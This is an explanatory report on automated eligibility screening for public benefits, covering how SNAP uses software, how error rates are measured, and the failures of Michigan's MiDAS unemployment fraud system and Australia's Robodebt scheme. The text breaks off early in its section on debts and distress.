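# Dignity and error costs in automated eligibility screening for public benefits

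## How do agencies automate eligibility checks, and what counts as an error?

Public benefits are payments and services that governments provide to people who meet set conditions, such as having a low income, losing a job or having a disability. Agencies check those conditions when a person applies and for as long as the benefits continue. Automated eligibility screening uses software for some or all of these checks. The software may only add up a household's income, or it may read the applicant's documents, look up government records and draft the decision. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that AI in this field is commonly used for client support, back-office processing and fraud detection.

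### The steps of a claim

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the United States food benefit, is a convenient example because the states run it under one set of published federal rules. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, puts the number of recipients at roughly 36 million. Benefit programs elsewhere follow similar steps, which the World Bank (2025) summarizes as assess, enroll, provide, and manage.

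Suppose a restaurant cook with two children, whose hours and pay change from week to week, applies for SNAP. Under a federal rule, the state has 30 days to decide, according to Connecticut's staff manual. Households that qualify for expedited service must get their benefits within seven days, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program. Software can already help at this first step. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to the states, describes a Kentucky chatbot that explains how to apply and a New Mexico bot that registers the application if the state already has a file on the applicant. In the memo, a "bot" is software that carries out set tasks by fixed rules.

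The agency then verifies what the cook has reported. She sends in payslips, which software can scan and upload to the eligibility system, and the agency compares her statements with other records. Federal law requires some of these data matches and leaves others to each state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a state that uses the federal income-verification system must tell applicants that it does.

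Software can work out a household's income and the amount due, while a civil servant interviews the applicant and certifies the case. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which staff from outside the civil service certify cases. One SNAP applicant in three is refused before that stage for failing to complete the process, not for being ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*.

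If the cook gets benefits, she must report certain changes and, at intervals, show again that she qualifies. This periodic check, called recertification, includes an interview at least every 12 months, except for some elderly and disabled households. Illinois has a bot that processes a periodic report by itself when nothing has changed and passes it to a caseworker when something has. Georgia's bot fills in certain recertification cases and marks mismatches between the form and the file, but a caseworker does the certifying.

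A household that does nothing at recertification loses its benefits without anyone deciding that it no longer qualifies. USDA's *SNAP Recertification Toolkit* (2018) describes many cases that close automatically in this way, after which the household reapplies within 30 days. These households probably qualified throughout. From 2027, recertification will be more frequent in both SNAP and Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, and states are giving some of the extra work to AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

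If the state later finds that it paid the cook too much, it must try to recover the excess, whoever caused the mistake. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sorts such claims into three types: intentional violation, inadvertent household error and agency error. The Congressional Research Service attributes about 62% of the money that states set out to recover in fiscal 2016 to recipients' mistakes, 28% to agencies' errors and 11% to fraud. Software can find the discrepancy, calculate the debt and send the letter. A state must also give back benefits that a household lost through the state's own error (eCFR, *Restoration of lost benefits*).

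The last step, which few claims reach, is a penalty for fraud. Fraud requires intent. State of Connecticut's *Intentional Program Violation* lists false statements, concealment and trafficking, which usually means selling benefits for cash. The state must obtain either a finding of guilt or the person's signature on a hearing waiver or consent agreement. The State of New Mexico excludes people from the program for one year after a first violation, two years after a second and permanently after a third. Software can pick out suspects and draft the charge, but an agency that goes straight from a mismatch between two income figures to a charge has not shown that the person meant to deceive.

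### Five kinds of system

A fixed-rule engine applies the program's conditions directly, for example by refusing anyone whose income is above a set limit. StateScoop describes state eligibility systems of this kind as translating federal, state and local policy into code and guiding caseworkers through the required steps. The same data always produce the same answer, so a mistake in coding a rule affects everyone in the same situation. Staff may not understand even a fixed formula. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined Medicaid home-care benefits, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

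Matching software compares a claim with a record that someone else keeps, such as a tax return, an employer's wage report or a death register. The comparison works if both describe the same person over the same period. A cook's statement of this month's income and her employer's wage total for three months can differ even though both are accurate. Axios reports that people can be removed from programs they qualify for because their income figures differ slightly on two aid applications.

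A risk score ranks claims by how likely they are to be wrong. Developers fit a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes to find features that tended to go with errors, and the model rates new claims by their resemblance to those cases. The agency reviews claims that score above a chosen cut-off. The score does not identify any mistake in the cook's claim. She may score high because other people with irregular earnings filed faulty claims. She can dispute a wage match with a payslip, but it is unclear what document she could use to dispute a score.

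A language-model assistant helps staff read and write. Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, is building one with the AI company Anthropic to answer caseworkers' questions about SNAP policy. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of another in Colorado's unemployment insurance office. When a former employee and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to send them further questions, and this assistant suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight adjudicators worked through past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others, and were randomly assigned to start with or without it. Reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with the tool found no clear difference in quality, and the tool saved an average of four seconds. All eight adjudicators still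 rated it useful. The state used a small model that it could run in its own secure system, so a stronger model might do better, but the trial shows that an office can misjudge a tool if it relies on its users' opinions.

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out several steps of a case by itself, such as reading documents, querying records and sending notices. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from the association of state technology chiefs, expects states to adopt agents gradually. Tools that draft letters would start to pre-fill forms and route documents for approval, and later guide an application "from intake to decision" while people keep final authority. Sometimes the tool stays the same and the agency lets it do more. Eight states reported having some agentic tools in production, a count that covers all of state government, not only benefits. An agent can also run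 a rule engine, a wage match or a risk score as one of its steps, which adds the agent's own errors to theirs.

USDA regulates SNAP software according to what it does. A state only has to give notice of a major change for bots and virtual agents that the department has already accepted. It needs advance approval for anything that uses AI and for tools that flag cases for review beyond the standard requirements. The application must explain, among other things, how the state would audit an individual action by the software when someone appeals.

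### Right and wrong decisions

Whatever the software, a decision about a claim can come out in four ways.

| | The agency pays | The agency refuses, cuts off or demands money back |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is entitled** | Correct payment | Wrongful decision |
| **The person is not entitled** | Wrongful payment | Correct refusal |

Wrongful decisions also include accusing an innocent person of fraud, and wrongful payments include overpaying an entitled household. Fraud screening uses terms from medical testing. A false positive is a correct claim that the system flags, and it becomes a wrongful decision when the agency acts on the flag. A false negative is a faulty claim that the system lets through.

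Using the table requires knowing who is entitled, and often nobody knows. When an applicant misses an interview and the agency refuses the claim, the file may never show whether the household would have qualified. An agency that counts only the mistakes it discovers will count few of these wrongful refusals.

Arguments about screening often use three measures. If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the base rate, or the share of all claims that are wrong or fraudulent, is 5%. Suppose a system flags 40 of the 50 wrong claims and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its false positive rate, the share of correct claims that it flags, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Its false discovery rate, the share of flagged claims that are correct, is 95 out of 135, or about 70%. The false discovery rate is much higher because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so flagging even a tenth of them produces more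 false flags than true ones.

Press reports often call any of these "the error rate". A reporter could just as fairly add the 95 false flags to the 10 missed claims, divide by 1,000 and print 10.5%. To interpret any such percentage, a reader needs to know what it is a share of. Magesh and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. Because that is a share of denials, an office that refused 30 of every 100 applicants would have refused about 13 of them incorrectly. SNAP's official payment error rate measures the dollars by which states overpay and underpay households on the program, so it leaves out people whom the state wrongly refused.

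### What happens after a flag

A flag is a system's signal that a claim may be wrong, before anyone acts on it. A flag by itself does the claimant little harm, but the next step can, as two of the bots in USDA's memo show. Georgia's bot marks a mismatch and leaves it for a caseworker. Texas's bot compares SNAP cases with vital-statistics and Social Security data. When it finds a perfect match between a person who lives alone and a reported death, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out, the formal warning that the state is about to cut or end benefits. Requiring a perfect match should keep mistakes rare, but when one happens, a living person receives that notice, while a mistake by Georgia's bot takes up some of a caseworker's time.

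Suppose a match suggests that the cook earns more than she reported. The agency can ask her about it, which takes her an afternoon of looking for payslips, but if the letter never reaches her, the agency may still close her case. It can hold up her application while it checks, so she waits for grocery money. Suspending her payments before asking is worse, because she goes without them until she proves her case. The agency can also demand repayment of money she spent on food months ago. Or it can accuse her of fraud, which calls her honesty into question and, if the accusation is upheld, can lead the state to bar her from the program. The same flag can lead to any of these five responses, and it is equally likely to be wrong in each case.

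Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, sorts systems by who bears the burden of a false positive. Los Angeles County uses prediction to prevent homelessness, and the government bears the burden of a mistake there because it helps someone who would have managed without it. Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud put the burden on claimants. Dedyaev argues that systems drift toward control more easily than they drift back, partly because money saved and violations detected are easier to count than crises prevented. The six American cases in the study were not chosen to represent the field, so they don't show how common this drift is, but it is useful to ask who bears the burden of false positives in any system.

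Agencies have two reasonable aims: to pay everyone who is entitled and to pay no one else. An agency could achieve either one without any software, by approving every claim or refusing every claim, but pursuing both is hard. SNAP overpaid an estimated $3.3 billion in fiscal 2017, and taxpayers can fairly complain about that, even though most of it was not fraud. The Congressional Research Service also warned that more complex eligibility checks can impede access to the program and may cost more than they save. Better information can serve both aims, as when a payslip settles what a wage total left unclear. But demanding more payslips prevents some overpayments and also denies benefits to some people who qualify but cannot get the paperwork in on time.

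## What went wrong in Michigan's unemployment fraud system?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to turn mismatches between records into findings of fraud. MiDAS produced tens of thousands of these findings, and the agency later reversed most of them.

The state had reasons to want better checks. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%. The Auditor General had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, also wanted to change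 how staff approached fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, CSG recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. That hesitation had presumably protected some innocent claimants along with some guilty ones.

### From a wage total to a flag

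Some fraud cases began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by telling the agency that the worker had quit. Others began with a cross-match. Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, while employers reported each worker's wages once a quarter. MiDAS flagged a claim if an employer had paid the claimant in the same quarter that the claimant drew benefits. Honest claimants often have both wages and benefits in a quarter because they lost or found a job partway through it.

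To tell an honest claim from a false one, the agency needed to know which weeks the person had worked. It asked employers for a weekly breakdown. When an employer did not send one, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and entered the result for every week. The agency called this method income spreading, and others call it income averaging.

Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings.

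| | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | About $1,083 a week | Nothing |
| Earnings reported while claiming | No claim yet | Nothing |
| Earnings MiDAS enters | $500 a week | $500 a week |

The employer's total and the roofer's report are both accurate, but the average is wrong for all 13 weeks. In the last seven, it adds $3,500 of income that the roofer did not have, so the file looks like that of someone who hid a steady job. If the roofer drew $300 a week in benefits, and weekly earnings of $500 would have ruled out the whole benefit, the apparent overpayment is $2,100. A quarterly total of $6,500 is equally consistent with six weeks of full-time work before the claim and 13 weeks of part-time work that the roofer concealed while claiming. Telling them apart would take the date of the roofer's last shift, which the average leaves out.

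The file of Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, shows this pattern. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and that it had overpaid her exactly $362 in each. The judge in her case did not object to using averaged earnings to start an inquiry into an overpayment, but he called a fraud finding based only on a conflict with those averages neither fair nor impartial.

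### Why silence counted as intent

Under Michigan law, fraud required an intentional and material misrepresentation that caused an overpayment. Wage records don't show intent, so the agency tried to establish intent with a two-question form, which MiDAS sent automatically after a flag. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, yes or no. The other asked why the claimant believed he or she was entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers.

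MiDAS then followed a logic tree, a fixed set of if-then rules. Judge Batchelder traces where each answer led in her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals decision available on FindLaw.

| Answer to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. I needed the money | Fraud |
| 2. I had not received my payment when I reported | Repayment, as a mistake |
| 3. I reported net pay instead of gross | Repayment, as a mistake |
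| 4. I did not understand how to report | Repayment, as a mistake |
| 5. I thought my employer reported my earnings | Repayment, as a mistake |
| 6. Someone else certified for me | Fraud |
| 7. Someone else filed my claim for me | Fraud |
| 8. Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

Answering "No" to the question about intent had no effect on the tree's result. A claimant could deny lying, tick "I needed the money" because it was true, and be found guilty of fraud. So could someone whose daughter had filled in the online form. None of the eight answers was "I met the conditions". Batchelder points out that the answers make sense only if the question was why the person had understated their income. The agency's project manager testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and likely fraud, before it sent the form. The tree was also bad at catching people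 who had committed fraud, since anyone who guessed that answer 4 was safe could escape the fraud penalty.

The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it reviewed had come from questionnaires that nobody returned. Online claimants had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. The questionnaire was titled as a request for information about "possible ineligibility or disqualification", and it did not contain the word "fraud". Online claimants received a generic email telling them to check their accounts. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it contacted had long since gone back to work and had little reason to open an old benefits account. The state agency did not try to confirm addresses, and when the post office returned letters, MiDAS kept sending mail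 to the same places.

The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived. In December 2014 she called the agency with her new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it found that she had committed fraud.

Some of the evidence favors the agency. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. That weakens her complaint that she had no notice. But it has little bearing on whether she lied to get benefits in 2013, and the agency itself overturned the fraud finding in 2017.

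Employees handled parts of some MiDAS cases. The plaintiffs at first alleged that staff hardly ever reviewed these decisions, but later argued instead that the oversight was cursory. Employees could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, and the files show their user names beside some stages and the word "batch" beside those that the software completed. But employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. In one instance, a staff member typed in handwritten answers that Hyon Pak had given two years earlier. The software closed his cases about four hours later, and the agency issued four fraud findings that day.

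### The bill

After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent the claimant three documents. One gave the reason for the overpayment, such as an undeclared wage. Another stated that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency, without giving any grounds. The third was the bill. The overpayment and fraud notices had the same title and form number, often carried different case numbers, and did not refer to each other.

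The penalty was four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more, and usually double for smaller amounts. Interest ran at 1% a month. The roofer would owe the $2,100 plus a penalty of $8,400, or $10,500 in all. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency, said that no other state had a penalty that high and that most charged 10% to 15%. At 15%, the roofer's penalty would be $315. The six-year search also gave interest time to build up. In Batchelder's example, a worker who drew $400 in benefits owes $3,232 four years later.

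Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take their state and federal tax refunds and, if those did not cover the debt, part of their wages. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and notices to her former husband's home. It billed her $9,355 for overpayments and $22,702 in penalties, and between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her refunds and pay. By her account, she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in 2016, and in January 2017 the agency asked the court not to cancel her debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. It reversed its fraud finding about a month later.

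The fund that receives penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. This doesn't prove that anyone adopted averaging to raise revenue, but money collected on false findings did appear as income in the state's accounts.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after claimants filed a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The district court's 2021 summary-judgment ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes what happened inside the agency. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director, said she acted because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Geskey testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". In September 2015 the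 Labor Department warned the agency that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, and Moffett-Massey replied that no rule clearly forbade it. That November the department formally found that Michigan had broken federal law, in part by finding willful misrepresentation without having an employee assess the claimant's credibility and intent. The state has since banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, according to the district court's 2018 ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*.

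### How many findings were wrong?

The best-known figure, that 93% of reviewed cases were not fraud, comes from a review that the agency carried out with the Labor Department in late 2016. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent. The state reviewed 22,427 of these, all decided automatically by the software, and found that 20,965 were not fraud.

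In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned to reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. The agency published final totals that August (Michigan Public, 2017).

| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
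| Late 2016, automatic decisions | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| To May 2017, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final totals, decided by computer | 40,195 | About 34,200 (85%) |
| Final totals, other cases | 22,589 | Roughly four in ten |

The last entry is an inference. MIRS News Service (2017) put the overall share of reversals at nearly 70%, which implies that about four in ten of the cases the computer had not decided were reversed. The earlier reviews are consistent with this estimate. If the 47.5% reversal rate had held for all 28,000 staff-involved cases, adding them to the 2016 batch would give an overall rate of about 68%.

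The 93% figure is the false discovery rate for one group of automatic decisions. Carr overstates the problem by giving it as the error rate of the whole system. It is not the false positive rate either, since none of the reviews counted the correct claims that went through the system without a finding.

The totals vary partly because the agency sometimes counted cases and sometimes people. The final review covered 62,784 unappealed cases involving 49,910 people, and appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, for a total of 67,739. The district court, citing a state spreadsheet, wrote that MiDAS had helped to decide the fraud cases of 67,740 "individuals", but the two totals are so close that the spreadsheet probably listed cases. The meaning of "automatic" also varied. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of its findings might have come from automatic decisions in the sense that the *Zynda*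 plaintiffs used, yet its final review classed 64% as decided by computer.

A reversal did not always mean that the agency had found the person innocent. In the staff-involved cases, 72% of the reversals concerned findings based on averaged wages. Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Reviewers under the *Zynda* settlement also overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. Some of these people may have received money they were not due, and a few may have lied, but the decisions were still wrongful because the state had accused them of fraud and could not support the accusation. The reviewers upheld 7,582 of the staff-involved findings and about 1,460 of the automatic ones, so by the agency's own later judgment MiDAS caught some real fraud.

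Fraud findings failed 93% of the time without an employee involved and 47.5% of the time with one, which suggests that employees helped. The size of the effect is unclear, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have handled easier ones.

Associated Press (2017) attributes the 93% figure to a state review that Congressman Sander Levin had requested, though several accounts credit the state's Auditor General, including Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the district court's 2018 ruling and Batchelder's dissent. The Auditor General separately examined the agency's procedures. A July 2015 memorandum criticized how the agency handled returned mail. An April 2016 audit found that the agency needed to do more to gather supporting information and to give claimants the facts and reasons behind a finding of false statements, and rated this a "material condition",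 its most serious category. The 93% figure is therefore the agency's assessment of its own decisions, which if anything makes it more credible, as the agency had little to gain from exaggerating its mistakes.

### Who paid, and who answered for it

In August 2017 the agency announced more than $20.8 million in refunds (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Only a minority of reversed cases, 13% by the May count, were due refunds, because the agency had often collected nothing yet. The refunds did not compensate anyone for an eviction or a bankruptcy. Two lawsuits sought damages, one against the state and the other against the officials and companies behind the system.

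In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, later the lead plaintiff against the state, that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. He sued, arguing that the agency had taken his property without due process, the constitutional guarantee of proper notice and a chance to be heard. Three weeks later, in September 2015, the agency agreed that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

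It had been unclear whether people could claim damages from Michigan for violating its own constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that they can, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority argued that a right nobody can enforce is only a hope. Two dissenters answered that creating a right to sue for money is the legislature's job, and the third would have kept an older, narrower test. The court assumed for its ruling that Bauserman's allegations were true, and the state settled for $20 million before a trial could determine whether they were.

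The settlement excluded most of the accused. In 2019 the same court had ruled that the time limit for claims began when the state first took a person's money. Claimants had six months to act, and Bauserman had sued on September 9, 2015, so the class could include only people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. That left out everyone the agency had begun collecting from in the system's first 17 months. Under this rule Mendyk's time would have run out in November 2014, more than two years before, by her account, she learned of the findings. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. By then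 the state had decided to replace MiDAS, and the agency had paid billions to real fraudsters during the pandemic.

Cahoo, Mendyk, Cole, Davison and Pak sued in federal court. The officials they named claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit considered only the complaint, which alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits immediately, with no human involved and no hearing. On those alleged facts, the court denied immunity and let the due process claim proceed, but it rejected the claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure.

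In 2020 the district court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but it refused to let the five plaintiffs represent everyone because the system had failed people in too many different ways. Some had received confusing notices and others none, and averaging had affected only some of them. The court would also have to decide in each case whether the person had actually known of the accusation. Suzette Heathcote, whose case followed the pattern of Batchelder's averaging example, then tried to join the suit, but the courts held that she had waited too long.

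When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit in 2023, four plaintiffs remained, and discovery had shown that none had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had made its findings about past claims, sent notices, allowed 30 days to appeal, and collected months or years later. Two of the three judges held that no earlier case clearly prohibited this, and gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, but they called the program "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and wrote that it made no sense to let a computer judge a claimant's intent or to spread income across a quarter. The third judge, Batchelder, would have sent the case to a jury. She thought the state had deprived people of their rights when it declared them guilty and billed them, so only the questionnaire counted as a warning.

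The ruling did not resolve the claims against the contractors. FAST Enterprises, which designed the platform, and CSG had argued that they did not cause the injuries and, as private companies, could not be sued for violating constitutional rights. The district court had refused to dismiss the claims, and according to FindLaw's text of the 2023 decision, they were still pending.

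## What went wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme?

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data from the tax office to claim debts from about 433,000 people who had received social security. The debts came to at least A$1.763 billion, and the government later admitted that they had no proper legal basis.

A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

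### From a tax record to a debt

A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on income in that fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over a longer period, sometimes the whole financial year. When software found a difference between the two records, Human Services automatically sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date.

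Some people sent payslips or bank statements, and the department used these to work out whether they owed anything. If a person did not reply, or sent too little, the software divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights in the period. It did the same for many people who logged on and confirmed that the employer and total were right, without any warning that the department would use their answer to raise a debt.

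Michigan made the same averaging mistake with quarterly wages, but a year's total can hide much longer spells without work. If an averaged fortnight came out above the amount a person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty. It then deducted money from current benefits or told former recipients to arrange repayment. It also used debt collectors and could seize tax refunds and money in bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

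In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department after it wrote to them. Officials could therefore expect averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### How the burden of proof moved

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Officers chose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

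Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax total without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Unlike recipients, the department could still legally demand records from employers, but it had stopped doing so routinely before raising a debt.

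The expected savings depended on this change. The government forecast that a package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt, and planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. A discrepancy does not prove a debt, and officers had already picked out the files most likely to yield money. Officials nevertheless appear to have assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies would yield debts much as the earlier files had. The remaining files probably had a lower base rate of real overpayments, so they needed more checking than the earlier ones, but they got less.

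From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Nobody had tested the screens on users. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same wages twice because an employer's name did not match. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

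### Why the debts were unlawful

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so to claim a debt, the government needed evidence that the person had earned more in particular fortnights than they had reported. Total earnings over a longer period are evidence of that only if something else shows that the person earned a steady amount throughout, and a person's failure to answer a letter does not show this.

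The scheme had two further legal defects. The letters included phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the department had not issued them under any legal provision that allowed it to require information. The 10% penalty applied to people who had failed to report a change in income, but the department had no evidence of that failure except the average.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services identified its main problem, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that the departments should work on that change. The change would have been hard to pass because it meant rewriting the conditions for benefits that people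 had received years earlier.

By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it stated, "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The Royal Commission found that this statement was false, and that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why the legal advice seemed to have reversed.

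### Why the warnings did not stop it

The faults became public within months of the full launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister. It explained that averaging gave wrong results, that people could not obtain old records, and that the department was charging penalties without confirming that it had reached the person. Ministers replied to critics that the system had not changed. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

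The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave him new advice from one of its lawyers, who thought the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" when a person had not supplied information. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision. At first, the department did not hand over the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials said the process had since changed to let people correct the tax data, although that opportunity had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not question the legality of averaging, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was sound.

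Averaging was not the last resort, because Human Services could still have asked the employer, as its officers used to do. The "last resort" argument does have some force, because people who really had been overpaid could keep the money if ignoring a letter were enough to defeat a debt.

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. By the end of May 2017, its members had rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases, according to the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*). One of those members, Terry Carney, had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years. He ruled that recipients did not have to choose between producing payslips and accepting a debt (The New Daily, 2023, *Flawed assumptions underpinned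 robodebt*).

The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case but never appealed, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. *Like reading your own obituary* (The Canberra Times) quotes Royal Commission findings that the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level and that an appeal to the second level would have made the cases public. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). A successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it. Few people could appeal, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

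In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and he said in September that averaged tax data could not support a debt without evidence of steady earnings over the same period. The government decided to settle the second case, *Amato*. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on tax data, and eight days later it consented to a court declaration that the debt in *Amato*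 was invalid.

### A rule that anyone could check

Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the scheme used no machine learning. In one version trialled in 2015, staff did the work by hand and still raised debts from tax data when people did not respond. The fault was in the rule that allowed this, and automation let the department apply it to hundreds of thousands of people.

Community groups, tribunal members and the government's own lawyers understood Robodebt's rule well enough to say what was wrong with it, so the scheme is a poor example of the common worry that automated systems cause harm because nobody can understand them. The system was opaque to the people who received the debts only because the department had not told them how it worked. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that agencies explain automated decisions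 in plain language and release their business rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny. This would have helped recipients see why their debts were wrong, but it would not have been enough to end the scheme, because the experts who had already found the mistake could not make the government correct it.

Robodebt did not use AI, so an agency that reserved its strictest checks for AI systems would have missed it. Reviewers would have caught the problem by asking whether the data could prove what the department claimed and what happened to people who did not answer.

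### Debts, distress and deaths

The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of the 433,000 people, according to Murphy. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower totals of A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. On Murphy's figures, the average claim was about A$4,070 a person.

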